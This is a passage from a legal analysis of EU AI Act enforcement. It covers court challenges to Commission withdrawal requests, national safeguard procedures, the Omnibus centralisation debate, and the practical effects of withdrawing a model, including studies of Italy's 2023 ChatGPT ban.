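| Preliminary findings | No | They are a step towards a decision |
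| Commission decision requesting access to a model | Probably | It specifies the access that the provider must give |
| Interim measures against a model | Yes | The Commission orders them by decision |
| Request to withdraw a model | Probably | A refusal can lead to a fine, but the Act does not call the request a decision |
| Fine | Yes | It is a final decision |

#### The case for a challenge

The best precedent for providers is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 15 March 1967*. Cement companies had notified the Commission of an agreement between them, and the notification protected them from fines while the Commission reviewed the agreement. The Commission then sent letters ending that protection. It argued that the letters only expressed an opinion, but the Court held that they were decisions because they exposed the companies to fines.

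A request under Article 93 seems to have a similar effect. If a provider has broken no rule but its model poses a systemic risk, it can lawfully keep the model on the market until the Commission requests a withdrawal. After that, it can be fined for keeping it there. The word "request" should not prevent a challenge, because courts look at the substance of an act, as confirmed by a merger judgment on the legal research site Lexploria.

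Article 94 of the AI Act also supports this view, because it gives model providers the right to know what remedies they have against a measure. Legislators would have had little reason to include that right if providers could not challenge the most important measures in Article 93.

The Court of Justice said in *Unibet* (2007), a case about Swedish gambling rules, that a company should not have to break the law to get a hearing in court. If a provider could challenge only the fine, it would have to disobey the request before it could go to court.

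#### The case against a challenge

The Commission could answer that the legislators deliberately chose "request" instead of "order". In a judgment summarised on Lexploria, the court held that companies cannot challenge "mere recommendations and opinions" or preparatory acts. The Court of Justice applied a similar rule in 2018, when it refused to hear Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling.

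Practical consequences alone do not make an act binding. In *Vereniging Prodifarma e.a. v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), a member of the Commission had written to a national government that an agreement on medicines might break competition rules. The Court of First Instance held that the companies could not challenge the letter, even though the government could take it into account in its own decision.

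The Commission could add that a request is only a step towards a possible fine. Before imposing a fine, it must send preliminary findings and hear the provider, who can then argue that the request was unlawful.

The case for allowing a challenge is stronger, because the Commission can fine a provider simply for refusing a request under Article 93. IBM could not be punished for ignoring the Commission's objections, and nobody could be fined for disregarding the letter in *Prodifarma*. The Commission could remove any doubt by making its requests in formal decisions.

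#### What the provider risks

This uncertainty is risky for the provider because the deadline to challenge a request can pass before the Commission imposes a fine. In the earlier example of a model that can help people attack power grids, the Commission requests a withdrawal on 13 April 2027, gives the provider until 11 May to comply and imposes a fine on 27 July. The deadline to challenge the request is 23 June. If the provider waits for the fine and a court then decides that the request itself could have been challenged, the provider may be too late to argue that the request was unlawful. EU courts generally do not let a company challenge a decision indirectly if it clearly could have challenged that decision directly in time.

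The provider should therefore sue by 23 June, even if it doubts that the court will hear the case. If the court rejects the case because the request is not binding, the provider loses time and legal costs but can still contest a later fine.

It must also decide by 11 May whether to withdraw the model. If it complies, it loses customers and revenue that it may never recover, even if it wins its case. If it refuses and its case fails, it could owe the maximum fine. A sincere belief that the request was unlawful would probably not protect it. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that wrong advice from a lawyer does not exempt a company from a fine.

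### Does an order stay in force during the court case?

A challenge in the EU courts does not suspend a decision, under Article 278 TFEU. The company must ask for interim relief separately, and has to meet three conditions:

- **A prima facie case:** its legal arguments are serious enough to deserve a full examination.
- **Urgency:** it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.
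- **The balance of interests:** its interest in a suspension outweighs the interest in applying the decision immediately.

Most companies have trouble with the second condition. Courts do not usually consider financial loss irreparable, because a company that wins can claim compensation. In practice, compensation is hard to win, since the company must prove that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law. Courts make an exception if the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position. They may also consider the resources of the company's corporate group.

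Pfizer asked for interim relief when the Council banned its antibiotic virginiamycin. The president of the Court of First Instance refused in June 1999, holding that public health had to take precedence over economic interests. The court did not give its final judgment until September 2002, so the ban would have kept the product off the market for more than three years even if Pfizer had won.

Amazon came closer to succeeding in a case under the Digital Services Act. The Commission had designated its store as a very large online platform, so Amazon had to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. Amazon argued that the archive would reveal business secrets. The president of the General Court suspended the duty in September 2023, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024.

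The vice-president accepted that Amazon had a prima facie case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm. But the public interest outweighed Amazon's, because a suspension could have delayed achieving the law's aims by several years and Amazon had not shown that its survival was at stake. The General Court dismissed Amazon's main case in November 2025.

By this standard, the developer of a leading model would probably not get a withdrawal suspended if the Commission had credible evidence of danger to the public. A small company with one product might be able to show that a ban would bankrupt it, but it would still have to overcome the public interest in safety. Interim relief seems more likely where the danger is slight, for example if the Commission requested a withdrawal over a missing summary of training data.

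A developer could also ask a court to suspend an order requiring it to give officials its model's weights, because a leak can't be undone. Its case would be weaker than Amazon's, since Amazon's data would have become public, whereas officials and experts must keep the weights secret. It would be weaker still if officials examined the weights on the developer's own machines.

National courts apply their own rules when a provider challenges a national order. In Germany, for example, a challenge generally suspends an administrative order automatically, unless a law provides otherwise or the authority orders immediate enforcement. A provider could therefore have to stop supplying a system in one country while a pending challenge lets it continue in another.

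### Who else can go to court?

Anyone who receives an order can challenge it in court. If a national authority orders an employer to stop using a hiring tool, the employer can sue even though another company made the tool. National law determines whether the tool's other customers can sue.

The EU courts let a company challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it shows that the decision concerns it directly and individually. In the Court of Justice's *Simmenthal S.p.A. v Commission of the European Communities* (1979), the Italian meat company Simmenthal was able to challenge a decision addressed to the member states. The decision set minimum prices for frozen beef based on bids that companies had already submitted, including Simmenthal's, so it affected an identifiable group.

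An airline whose rebooking assistant runs on a withdrawn model would probably fail this test, because nothing would distinguish it from the thousands of other businesses that could also lose tools built on the model. It could instead ask to intervene in support of the developer's case, if it can show a direct interest in the result. If the developer does not sue, the airline may have no way to challenge the withdrawal in the EU courts.

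#### Can a complainant force an authority to act?

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, authorities must take complaints about AI systems into account, but they do not have to order a correction or withdrawal. The Act also sets no deadline for a reply. By contrast, EU data protection law lets people go to court if a regulator does not handle their complaint or update them within three months. Under the AI Act, a complainant must rely on any remedies national law provides against an inactive authority.

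Article 265 TFEU allows legal action against an EU institution that unlawfully fails to act. The complainant must first ask the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. People can generally use this procedure only to demand an act that the Commission should have addressed to them or that would concern them directly and individually. The Commission would address a request to withdraw a model to the model's developer, so a user could not use Article 265 to force the Commission to make that request.

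Companies that build on a model have slightly stronger rights because they can complain formally under Article 89. In competition law, complainants can challenge the Commission's decision to reject their complaint, and a company that builds on a model could argue that it should be able to do the same under the AI Act. If it won, the Commission would have to reconsider the complaint but could still decide not to act.

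Qualified consumer organisations can sue companies on behalf of consumers without going through the authorities, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the EU directive on representative actions. If a national authority ignored complaints about a manipulative companion chatbot, such an organisation could ask a national court to order the provider to stop breaking the Act.

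## Could national authorities and the Commission clash?

They could, and the Commission's decision is usually final outside the courts. If a national authority bans an AI system and somebody objects in time, the Commission decides whether the ban extends across the EU or ends. Member states have no equivalent way to object when the AI Office orders a withdrawal. However, neither side can stop a data protection authority or a prosecutor from acting against the same system under another law.

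### The Union safeguard procedure

A national ban applies in only one country until it has gone through the Union safeguard procedure. The main provision is Article 81, which the European Commission reproduces on its help site for the Act, and the rest of the procedure is in Article 79(7) to (9).

The procedure starts when an authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of a provisional measure under Article 79(5). Other authorities must then report any measures of their own, anything else they know about the breach, and any objection. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches a prohibition, and one objection is enough to trigger a Commission review. The provider cannot object, though it can try to persuade its home authority to do so.

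If nobody objects in time, the Act treats the measure as justified, and authorities in every other country must restrict the system too. One regulator's decision can therefore take effect across the EU even if no other authority has examined the system.

If somebody objects, the Commission consults the national authority and the operator, evaluates the measure and rules on it. It has six months from the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice, so an objection on the last possible day leaves it only about half that time. The first ban stays in force in the meantime. The Act has no provision for a missed Commission deadline.

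If the Commission upholds the measure, all member states must take "appropriate restrictive measures", which need not be identical. If it finds the measure unjustified, the country that imposed it must lift it. If the system breached the Act because the technical standard its provider followed was inadequate, the Commission also starts a separate procedure, which can end with the standard losing its official recognition.

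Article 82(3) to (5) has different rules for high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous:

| | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice | Compliant but dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 3 months | 30 days | No objection needed |
| Commission's deadline | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification | None |
| If nobody objects | All member states must restrict the system | All member states must restrict the system | Commission reviews the measure anyway |
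| If the Commission upholds the measure | All member states must restrict the system | All member states must restrict the system | No stated duty for other member states |

Suppose a Spanish authority finds that a medical triage tool underestimates the risk of heart attacks in women, even though it complies with the AI Act, and orders the provider to fix it. Spain must immediately inform the Commission, which must review the order and can propose a different measure, such as a warning to hospitals. The provider must correct the tool everywhere in the EU. But if it refuses, Article 82 does not require other countries to restrict the tool, even after the Commission has found Spain's order justified.

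### The Latvian lawnmower

EU product laws have long had similar procedures, which can be slow to correct a mistake. The General Court's *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017) describes one example, a dispute over an Italian lawnmower.

In April 2013 Latvia's consumer authority obtained several electric mowers made by GGP. A Slovenian laboratory measured 87 millimetres between the blade's edge and the rear wall of its housing. The 2010 version of the technical standard required at least 120. GGP had followed the 2006 version, which set no exact distance, and argued that this version remained valid until September 2013, when GGP stopped making the mower. Latvia announced a sales ban in March 2014 and notified the Commission on 1 July.

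The Commission found the ban justified in June 2015. A month later, the Swedish authorities cited that decision when they announced that nobody could sell or use the mower in Sweden. GGP sued and failed to get the decision suspended, but won the case in January 2017. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018) summarises the reasons. The Commission had shown that the mower failed the newer standard, but not that it breached the safety requirements themselves, and the older standard still gave GGP a presumption of compliance at the time.

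In December 2018, nearly two years after losing in court, the Commission ruled that Latvia's ban was not justified. Latvia had kept the ban in place until then. The process took almost four and a half years from the notification.

The AI Act's six-month deadline would have brought the Commission's first decision forward to the end of 2014. It would not have shortened the court case, and the Act sets no deadline for a new decision after a court annuls the first one. GGP probably lost few sales, because it no longer made the mower, but a company with one AI product might not survive a wait that long.

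AI standards are late and will probably change often, so authorities could easily repeat Latvia's mistake. An authority that tests a hiring tool against the newest standard must check whether the provider could still rely on an older one.

In one respect the AI Act protects providers less than the machinery rules did. Those rules required the Commission to examine every national ban, but under the AI Act the Commission rules on a ban for a breach only if somebody objects. If Latvia mistakenly banned an AI system and nobody objected, the 26 other member states would have to follow the ban. The provider would have no Commission decision to challenge, so it would have to fight the original ban in a Latvian court. The Act has no rule for undoing the other countries' restrictions if the provider wins.

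### A national ban that the Commission considers unlawful

Suppose Finland's authority bans an app that detects stress in lorry drivers' voices, treating it as prohibited emotion recognition at work. The Commission thinks the safety exception applies because the app is meant to prevent crashes.

The Commission has 30 days to object and must rule within 60. If it rules against Finland, Finland must lift the ban. Finland can challenge the ruling in the General Court, but doing so does not suspend the ruling. If Finland refuses to comply, the Commission can bring infringement proceedings, which are slow. The Commission's reading of the exception is not final, since only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

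The Commission may lose its chance to object if it misses the 30-day limit. The safer reading is that the limit binds both national authorities and the Commission, because Article 79(8) treats a measure as justified if neither has objected in time. Article 81(1) could be read as applying the limit only to national authorities, because the limit appears next to their objections and not next to the Commission's own view.

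The Finnish authority might be able to avoid the Article 81 procedure, which covers measures notified under Article 79(5). If the authority banned the app as a danger to users' health under Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 81 would not apply on its wording. The Commission would then have to rely on infringement proceedings, but the ban would not spread automatically to other countries.

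### The argument over centralisation

Under the safeguard procedure, a national authority acts first. The Omnibus ruled this out for the systems it reserved to the AI Office, and governments argued about that change for months.

The Commission's main reasons were efficiency and consistency. In its slides for national officials, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the Commission estimated that it would need 53 additional full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy from other work, while national authorities would need 117 between them for the same tasks. It also pointed out that it already supervised very large platforms under the DSA. The saving is plausible, because otherwise many countries would each need specialists in the same few chatbots, but the Commission stood to gain the power and made the estimate itself.

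Many governments were unconvinced. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their responses to a February draft:

- **The Netherlands** feared a "regulatory gap": if the AI Office declined to act, national authorities could not step in. It also expected the Office's remit to grow as smaller organisations learned to build general-purpose models.
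- **Germany** supported central supervision of AI in very large platforms and of systems from developers of models with systemic risk. It objected to displacing specialist regulators, such as financial supervisors, and to choosing the regulator by who developed the model instead of by the system's risk.
- **Austria** argued that systems for police, border control and courts need a supervisor that is independent of politics, which the Commission is not. It also wanted national authorities to keep enforcing the prohibitions.
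- **Estonia** questioned why the Office should handle cases with no cross-border element.
- **Ireland**, where many large platforms have their EU headquarters, wanted to see first whether the DSA's division of powers had worked.
- **Poland** saw technical advantages in the change but worried that the Commission would gain access to public bodies' data on millions of people.

Spain had no objections to the main proposal. Sweden supported several of the amendments but wanted national authorities to be able to refuse requests for help that would disrupt their own work.

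Data protection authorities took a middle position. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepted that central supervision would have benefits. Like the Netherlands, they doubted that national authorities could start a case if the AI Office "does not want to". They also wanted the Office to coordinate closely with them on risks to privacy.

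Parliament resisted less. Its first draft report made only minor changes to the Commission's proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. Parliament's negotiating position did ask for data protection authorities to take part in the AI Office's "sandbox", a supervised scheme for testing new systems. Parliament approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law emphasises giving the Office enough staff and money to do its work within a reasonable time.

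The critics won exceptions and procedural rights, but the principle of exclusive competence survived:

| Request | Result in the final law |
|---|---|
| Let national authorities act if the AI Office does not (EDPB and EDPS) | No, but the Office must answer a reasoned request within four months |
| Keep financial supervisors in charge (Germany) | Only for systems that banks provide themselves |
| Keep the prohibitions under national control (Austria) | No |
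| Limit the Office to cross-border cases (Estonia) | No |
| Let the home country's authority act first on platforms (Ireland) | No |
| Involve national authorities when the Office needs access to public bodies' systems (Poland) | Yes, in Article 75(1c) |
| Allow authorities to refuse to help the Office (Sweden) | No such right in Article 75(1b) |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, only partly meets one of the data protection authorities' requests. They wanted Article 75 to exclude AI that EU institutions develop or use, but the exclusion appears only in a recital. Read literally, Article 75(1) would make the Commission its own supervisor if it built a chatbot on its own model. Article 74(9), which puts such systems under the EDPS's supervision, should prevent this.

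### When the AI Office declines to act

Suppose a model developer sells employers an office assistant that runs on the developer's own model and reads workers' emotions from their video calls. A Danish authority wants the assistant taken off the market, but only the AI Office can order the developer to do that.

Article 75(2a), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, lets the Danish authority send the Office a reasoned request. The request must name the company and set out the facts, the rules the company has allegedly broken and the harm. It goes through the country's single point of contact, so a country that has not appointed one may have trouble using this route. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not.

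Four months is a long wait for a decision on whether to start. A refusal also leaves the Danish authority unable to act against the developer, so the regulatory gap the Netherlands feared remains.

The Danish authority can partly get around this because it still supervises the employers that use the assistant. The Act prohibits companies from selling AI for reading workers' emotions and employers from using it that way. The authority can therefore order Danish employers to stop using the feature, even though it cannot order the developer to stop supplying it. If it sent such an order to every employer in the country, the developer would argue that this was in effect a withdrawal, and the authority would answer that each employer was breaking the law.

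Denmark could also go to the EU courts. Unlike a private complainant, a member state that accuses the Commission of unlawfully failing to act does not have to show that the failure affects it individually. But it would have to prove the Commission had a duty to act, and the Act leaves the AI Office considerable discretion.

### Could a country ban a model by banning everything built on it?

Suppose 40 companion apps in the Netherlands run on one general-purpose model, and the model's responses pressure lonely teenagers to stay online in ways that seriously harm them. The Dutch authority can act against the apps, because the companies that sell them did not develop the model, but it cannot act against the model itself.

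Article 88(1) gives only the Commission the power to enforce model providers' duties, but a national order against an app for exploiting teenagers' vulnerability enforces Article 5 instead. Even 40 such orders would not be unlawful just because of their combined effect on the underlying model.

However, the authority would have to go through the full Article 79 procedure for each app. Some providers may have added filters that solve the problem. If the authority tested three apps and copied its findings into 40 orders, the Commission could object under Article 81 that it had not shown a breach by the other 37. The Commission could also argue that the authority was really enforcing rules on the model.

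The result could be unfair even if every order was lawful. If the model's developer also sold a companion app, that app would stay on the Dutch market unless the AI Office acted, while smaller competitors' apps were removed.

The Act encourages cooperation in such cases, but the Commission controls most of it:

- **Article 75(2)** requires an authority to work with the AI Office if it has sufficient reason to think that a general-purpose AI system, which deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, breaks the rules. It must also inform the Board and other authorities. It does not need the Office's permission to continue.
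- **Article 75(3)** lets an authority that is investigating a high-risk system get information about the model through the Office, but only after making "all appropriate efforts" to get it itself.
- **Article 88(2)** lets an authority ask the Commission to use its powers over models, if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its own work.

Only Article 88(2) would address the cause of the problem, but it is an authority's weakest right to request action. It sets the Commission no deadline and does not require it to explain a refusal. The Dutch authority therefore has a stronger right to an answer about the developer's own app than about the model that runs all 41 apps.

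### When a country opposes an AI Office withdrawal

The opposite conflict arises if the AI Office orders the withdrawal of a chatbot that a country wants to keep, perhaps because its schools rely on it. Under Article 75(1d), the Office must notify the national authority before it takes the decision. The Act sets no minimum notice, so the Office could do this just a day earlier. It must also consult the authorities "where appropriate", but it decides when consultation is appropriate. Austria had asked for a duty to consult because the February draft made consultation optional.

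The country has no veto, and the Board does not vote on the decision. Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to give the Office the help it needs to enforce its decisions. The paragraph on notice refers to withdrawal from "a national market", which suggests the Office could limit an order to certain countries. A government could therefore ask for an exception or a longer transition, but the Office would not have to agree.

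#### Does Article 81 cover the AI Office's own measures?

A government might try to object under Article 81 instead. Article 75a(1) gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, and an Omnibus recital describes its role and responsibility as those of such an authority. In its 2025 slides, the European Commission also accepted that the Office must follow the cooperation duties between these authorities. A government could argue that those duties include notifying others of a ban and letting them object.

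The wording of the Act weighs against this argument. Article 81 concerns objections to a measure taken by "another market surveillance authority", and Article 3(26) defines such an authority as a national one. The same slides state that the AI Office is not a market surveillance authority, although it has the powers of one. The procedure would also make little sense here, because the Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission would be ruling on its own decision.

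Article 81 therefore almost certainly does not apply. A government that opposes a withdrawal has to sue in the General Court. It does not need to prove that the decision affects it individually, but the withdrawal stays in force unless the court suspends it.

#### Can the Commission judge its own earlier work?

The Commission may also have a stake in a dispute about a national ban. Suppose it investigated the companion-app model, accepted the developer's promise to add safeguards and closed the case. A year later the Dutch authority bans an app because those safeguards do not work, and Ireland objects. If the Commission upholds the ban, it effectively admits that the promise it accepted was inadequate.

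Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". The Commission told governments that the Office does not have to meet the same independence requirements. But the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to impartial treatment by EU institutions, including the Commission.

EU courts have long allowed the Commission to both investigate and decide competition cases, because judges can review the result. Its double role under the AI Act would therefore not be enough to annul a decision, but its choice of staff could be. In *August Wolff* (2019), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision about a hormone cream because a lead expert in the EU's assessment worked for the German medicines regulator, which was in a legal dispute with the manufacturer over the same product. The Court held that the procedure had to rule out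 legitimate doubts about bias, so the manufacturer did not have to prove that the expert was actually biased.

The Commission could reduce this risk by assigning the Dutch case to officials who had not worked on the model and by asking the scientific panel for an opinion, though the Act requires neither step.

### Several authorities and one chatbot

These rules apply only to enforcement of the AI Act. Article 2(7) leaves data protection law intact, so if a country's ban fails under Article 81, its data protection authority may still be able to block the same system. Italy's authority used data protection law to block ChatGPT in 2023.

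Several authorities can become involved in a single case, as happened after Grok produced sexualised images for users of X. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and later that month it opened an investigation under the DSA. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation. Two weeks later Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its own inquiry, because X's European company is based in Dublin. No authority could use the AI Act at the time, but in December the Act's new ban on systems that produce such images gave the AI Office a further basis for action.

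| Authority | Law | What it can do about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | DSA | Order X to reduce the risks; fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Data protection law | Ban the use of people's photographs; fine X up to 4% of turnover |
| French prosecutors | Criminal law | Prosecute the company or individuals |
| AI Office | AI Act | Order Grok's withdrawal; fine its provider up to 7% of turnover |

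These powers overlap, and a decision by one authority doesn't prevent another from acting. If the Commission decided under the DSA that X's new filters were good enough, the Irish data protection authority could still forbid X to process photographs of real people, so X would have to satisfy whichever authority was strictest. Other countries' data protection authorities normally leave such a case to Ireland, but in an emergency they can impose their own measures for up to three months.

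EU law limits repeated punishment more than repeated orders. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's Omnibus text, authorities enforcing the AI Act and the DSA should exchange views regularly and take account of fines others have already imposed for the same conduct. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted two sets of proceedings over the same conduct if the laws have different aims, the authorities coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate. A second fine could therefore be unlawful, or at least have to be smaller. An order to stop producing the images is not a punishment, so an earlier fine would not prevent it.

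Authorities that interpret each other's laws must also cooperate. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court held that a competition authority examining a company's use of personal data must consult the data protection authorities and may not depart from their decision on the same conduct. The AI Office would probably have a similar duty if it had to decide whether Grok's use of photographs was lawful.

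Sharing evidence is harder, because Article 75a(8) limits the use of information that the AI Office collects in its investigations to the purposes of the AI Act. The Office may therefore be unable to give its test results on Grok to the Irish authority for a data protection case, even if both are investigating the same images.

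## What would withdrawing a widely used model do in practice?

If a provider agreed to withdraw a general-purpose model that runs on its own servers, the model could become unavailable in the EU within a day, along with many products built on it. A model that anyone can download would stay in use, because nobody can take back all the copies. The AI Act gives businesses that depend on a withdrawn model no transition period, so the Commission would usually have to consider milder restrictions first. A large American provider might not believe a threat of full removal.

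### What do "withdraw" and "recall" mean for a model?

Article 93 applies withdrawal and recall to models, but the Act's definitions of those terms, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, cover only AI systems. The obvious solution is to read "model" for "system" in both definitions. Withdrawal would then stop further supply, and recall would return or disable the copies that customers already have. A provider could object that the Act deliberately treats models and systems differently, since *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu states that the notion of a model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". But a court is unlikely to conclude that two of the three measures in Article 93 mean nothing.

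If the Commission's request were vague, the provider would have a better argument against a fine for disobeying it. Fines require intent or negligence, and a provider that followed a reasonable reading of the request could deny both. The Commission should therefore specify what it wants, such as closing all European accounts by a certain date.

| How customers get the model | Withdrawal | Recall | What the request cannot reach |
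|---|---|---|---|
| From the provider's servers | Provider stops supplying it in the EU | Provider closes existing accounts | People who disguise their location |
| In another company's product, connected to the provider's servers | Provider accepts no new business customers | Provider cuts the connection | Products that get the model through a company outside the EU |
| In another company's product, as a copy on its own machines | Provider stops delivering copies | Provider disables the copies or tells customers to delete them | Offline copies and customers who ignore the provider |
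| As a free download | Provider removes its download page | Provider can do almost nothing | Existing copies, other download sites and modified versions |

Withdrawal and recall are hard to tell apart for a model that runs on the provider's servers. Under a narrow reading, a withdrawal would only stop sales to new customers. But the provider supplies the model again each time the model answers a question, so a withdrawal could also cut off existing customers, which would leave nothing to recall.

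Many businesses buy access to a model from a cloud company rather than from its developer. The Commission can send an Article 93 request only to the model's provider, which in this case is the developer. A cloud company that only resells the model is not a "distributor" under the Act, because Article 3(7) defines distributors as companies that supply AI *systems*. The Commission would have to rely on the developer to end the resale, and the developer's contract with the cloud company might not let it do so at short notice.

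Downloadable models are the hardest to remove, because other websites may offer the same files and people can modify the copies they have. If a company retrains a copy so heavily that the company becomes the provider of a new model, the Commission must make a separate request for that model. National authorities can act against some systems that run on the remaining copies, but Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or transparency rules.

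A company outside the EU could also keep using the withdrawn model and send the results to European clients. Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but it does not mention models.

### What happens to products built on the model?

The Act's enforcement articles do not require a company to stop using or selling a system just because the Commission has had the underlying model withdrawn. Many systems would stop working anyway. The airline's rebooking assistant from the earlier example would fail as soon as the model's developer cut off its access to the model. If the airline ran its own copy of the model, it could continue unless the developer disabled the copy or an authority found that the assistant itself breached the Act.

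From December 2027, Article 26(5) will also require users of high-risk systems to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Suppose a hospital learns that the Commission has requested the withdrawal of the model behind its triage tool. The hospital would probably have to stop using the tool if the model gives dangerous medical advice. It might not have to if the problem is that the model helps criminals break into computers, since the triage tool may be no more dangerous than before.

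The enforcement articles also contain no transition period and no protection for critical users such as hospitals. The Commission can set a later deadline for these users, but it does not have to find out who depends on the model. Article 94 gives the model's provider the right to comment, but the provider's customers may have quite different interests.

Switching to another model can take a long time because the airline would have to adapt its instructions and filters and test everything again. For a high-risk system, replacing the model may also count as a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines partly as an unplanned change that affects compliance. The provider might then need a new conformity assessment before it could sell the system.

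A forced switch to a new underlying model could be especially expensive for older high-risk systems, because it would probably end their exemption from the Act's high-risk requirements. For example, a company that had sold the same hiring tool since 2025 could lose its exemption in 2028 if it had to replace another company's faulty model.

Contracts could solve part of this problem. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, but it does not require the supplier to give notice of a likely withdrawal. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts and could include a notice period, though a supplier could not promise more time than the Commission allowed.

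### What could a milder restriction look like?

The Act has no list of restrictions, but the Commission could request several:

- **No new customers:** existing users keep the model while the provider fixes it. This would limit the spread of a risk without interrupting anyone's work, but would not stop an attacker who already has an account.
- **A disabled capability:** the provider stops the model from running code or browsing the web, for example, but it can still translate documents.
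- **Vetted users only:** security firms and hospitals keep access after identity checks, while anonymous accounts lose it.
- **An earlier version:** the provider replaces a faulty update with the previous version. This works only if the earlier version is safer and the provider can still run it.

A provider might challenge a request to disable a capability by arguing that the request is for a mitigation measure under Article 93(1)(b), which requires an evaluation first, rather than a restriction under point (c). The best test is probably whether the request changes the model itself or only what the provider supplies. Under that test, turning off web access is a restriction, while retraining the model to refuse certain questions is mitigation.

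These options mostly work for models that run on the provider's servers. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot vet who uses it, switch off a capability in their copies or force them back to an earlier version.

#### How proportionality favours these measures

EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate. The Court of Justice set out the test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to cattle. The test would apply if the Commission wanted to withdraw the model in the earlier example, which can help people attack power grids.

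- The withdrawal must be **suitable**, so it has to reduce the danger. It probably would if the developer hosts the model, but might achieve little if attackers already have copies.
- It must be **necessary**, so the Commission has to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. If limiting access to vetted users would stop the attackers, the Commission should request that instead. It does not have to accept a filter that attackers can easily get around.
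- It must **not be excessive**, so the harm it causes cannot be out of proportion to the danger it prevents. The Commission would have to consider the hospitals and businesses that would lose the model.

The test does not rule out complete bans, and the Court upheld one in *Fedesa*. But a provider that offered a workable restriction would have a strong argument against withdrawal.

The third condition becomes harder to meet as more people rely on a model. Withdrawing a model with a few thousand users might cause only inconvenience, but suddenly removing one that hospitals depend on could endanger patients.

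Depending on the risk, the danger may also increase with the number of users. If a model gives harmful medical advice, more users mean more victims, so its popularity also strengthens the case for removal. If the danger comes from a few skilled hackers, millions of ordinary users add little to it but make removal much more disruptive. In that case, the Commission would have good reason to restrict only the hackers' access.

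### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT?

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT let economists measure what happens when people lose an AI tool. During the ban, which lasted about four weeks, they could compare Italians with people in similar countries who kept access. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues add in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator acted without warning and for privacy reasons, not economic ones. This makes it less likely that something else caused the changes they observed.

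#### The first few days

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it.

They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of the Italians' output, except that Italians resolved fewer reported problems. The share of users who closed at least one such "issue" on a given day, which averaged 1.4%, fell by 0.45 percentage points.

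Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these users down. The evidence for the increase in activity is weak, because the increase was significant at best at the 10% level after they corrected for testing many outcomes. The evidence for the increase in accepted code is stronger. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which could include people with six years of practice.

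Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. An index of Google searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on the first working day and was 21 points higher on average that week. The index doesn't measure how many people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT. The number of people using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%.

An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a more dramatic result: output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. This figure covered only software releases by users who listed an organisation on their profile. Releases are rare, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points from a daily rate of 2.4%. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so its results are the ones to use.

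#### The whole month

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, as measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes. It also reduced the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6%.

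Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, but Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices did better without it. The two studies used different comparison countries and measures, but the length of the period studied probably matters most. Four days may be too short to show an effect on projects that take weeks, so the longer study is a better guide to a lasting withdrawal.

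The ban affected financial analysts as well as programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

#### Would the effects be larger now?

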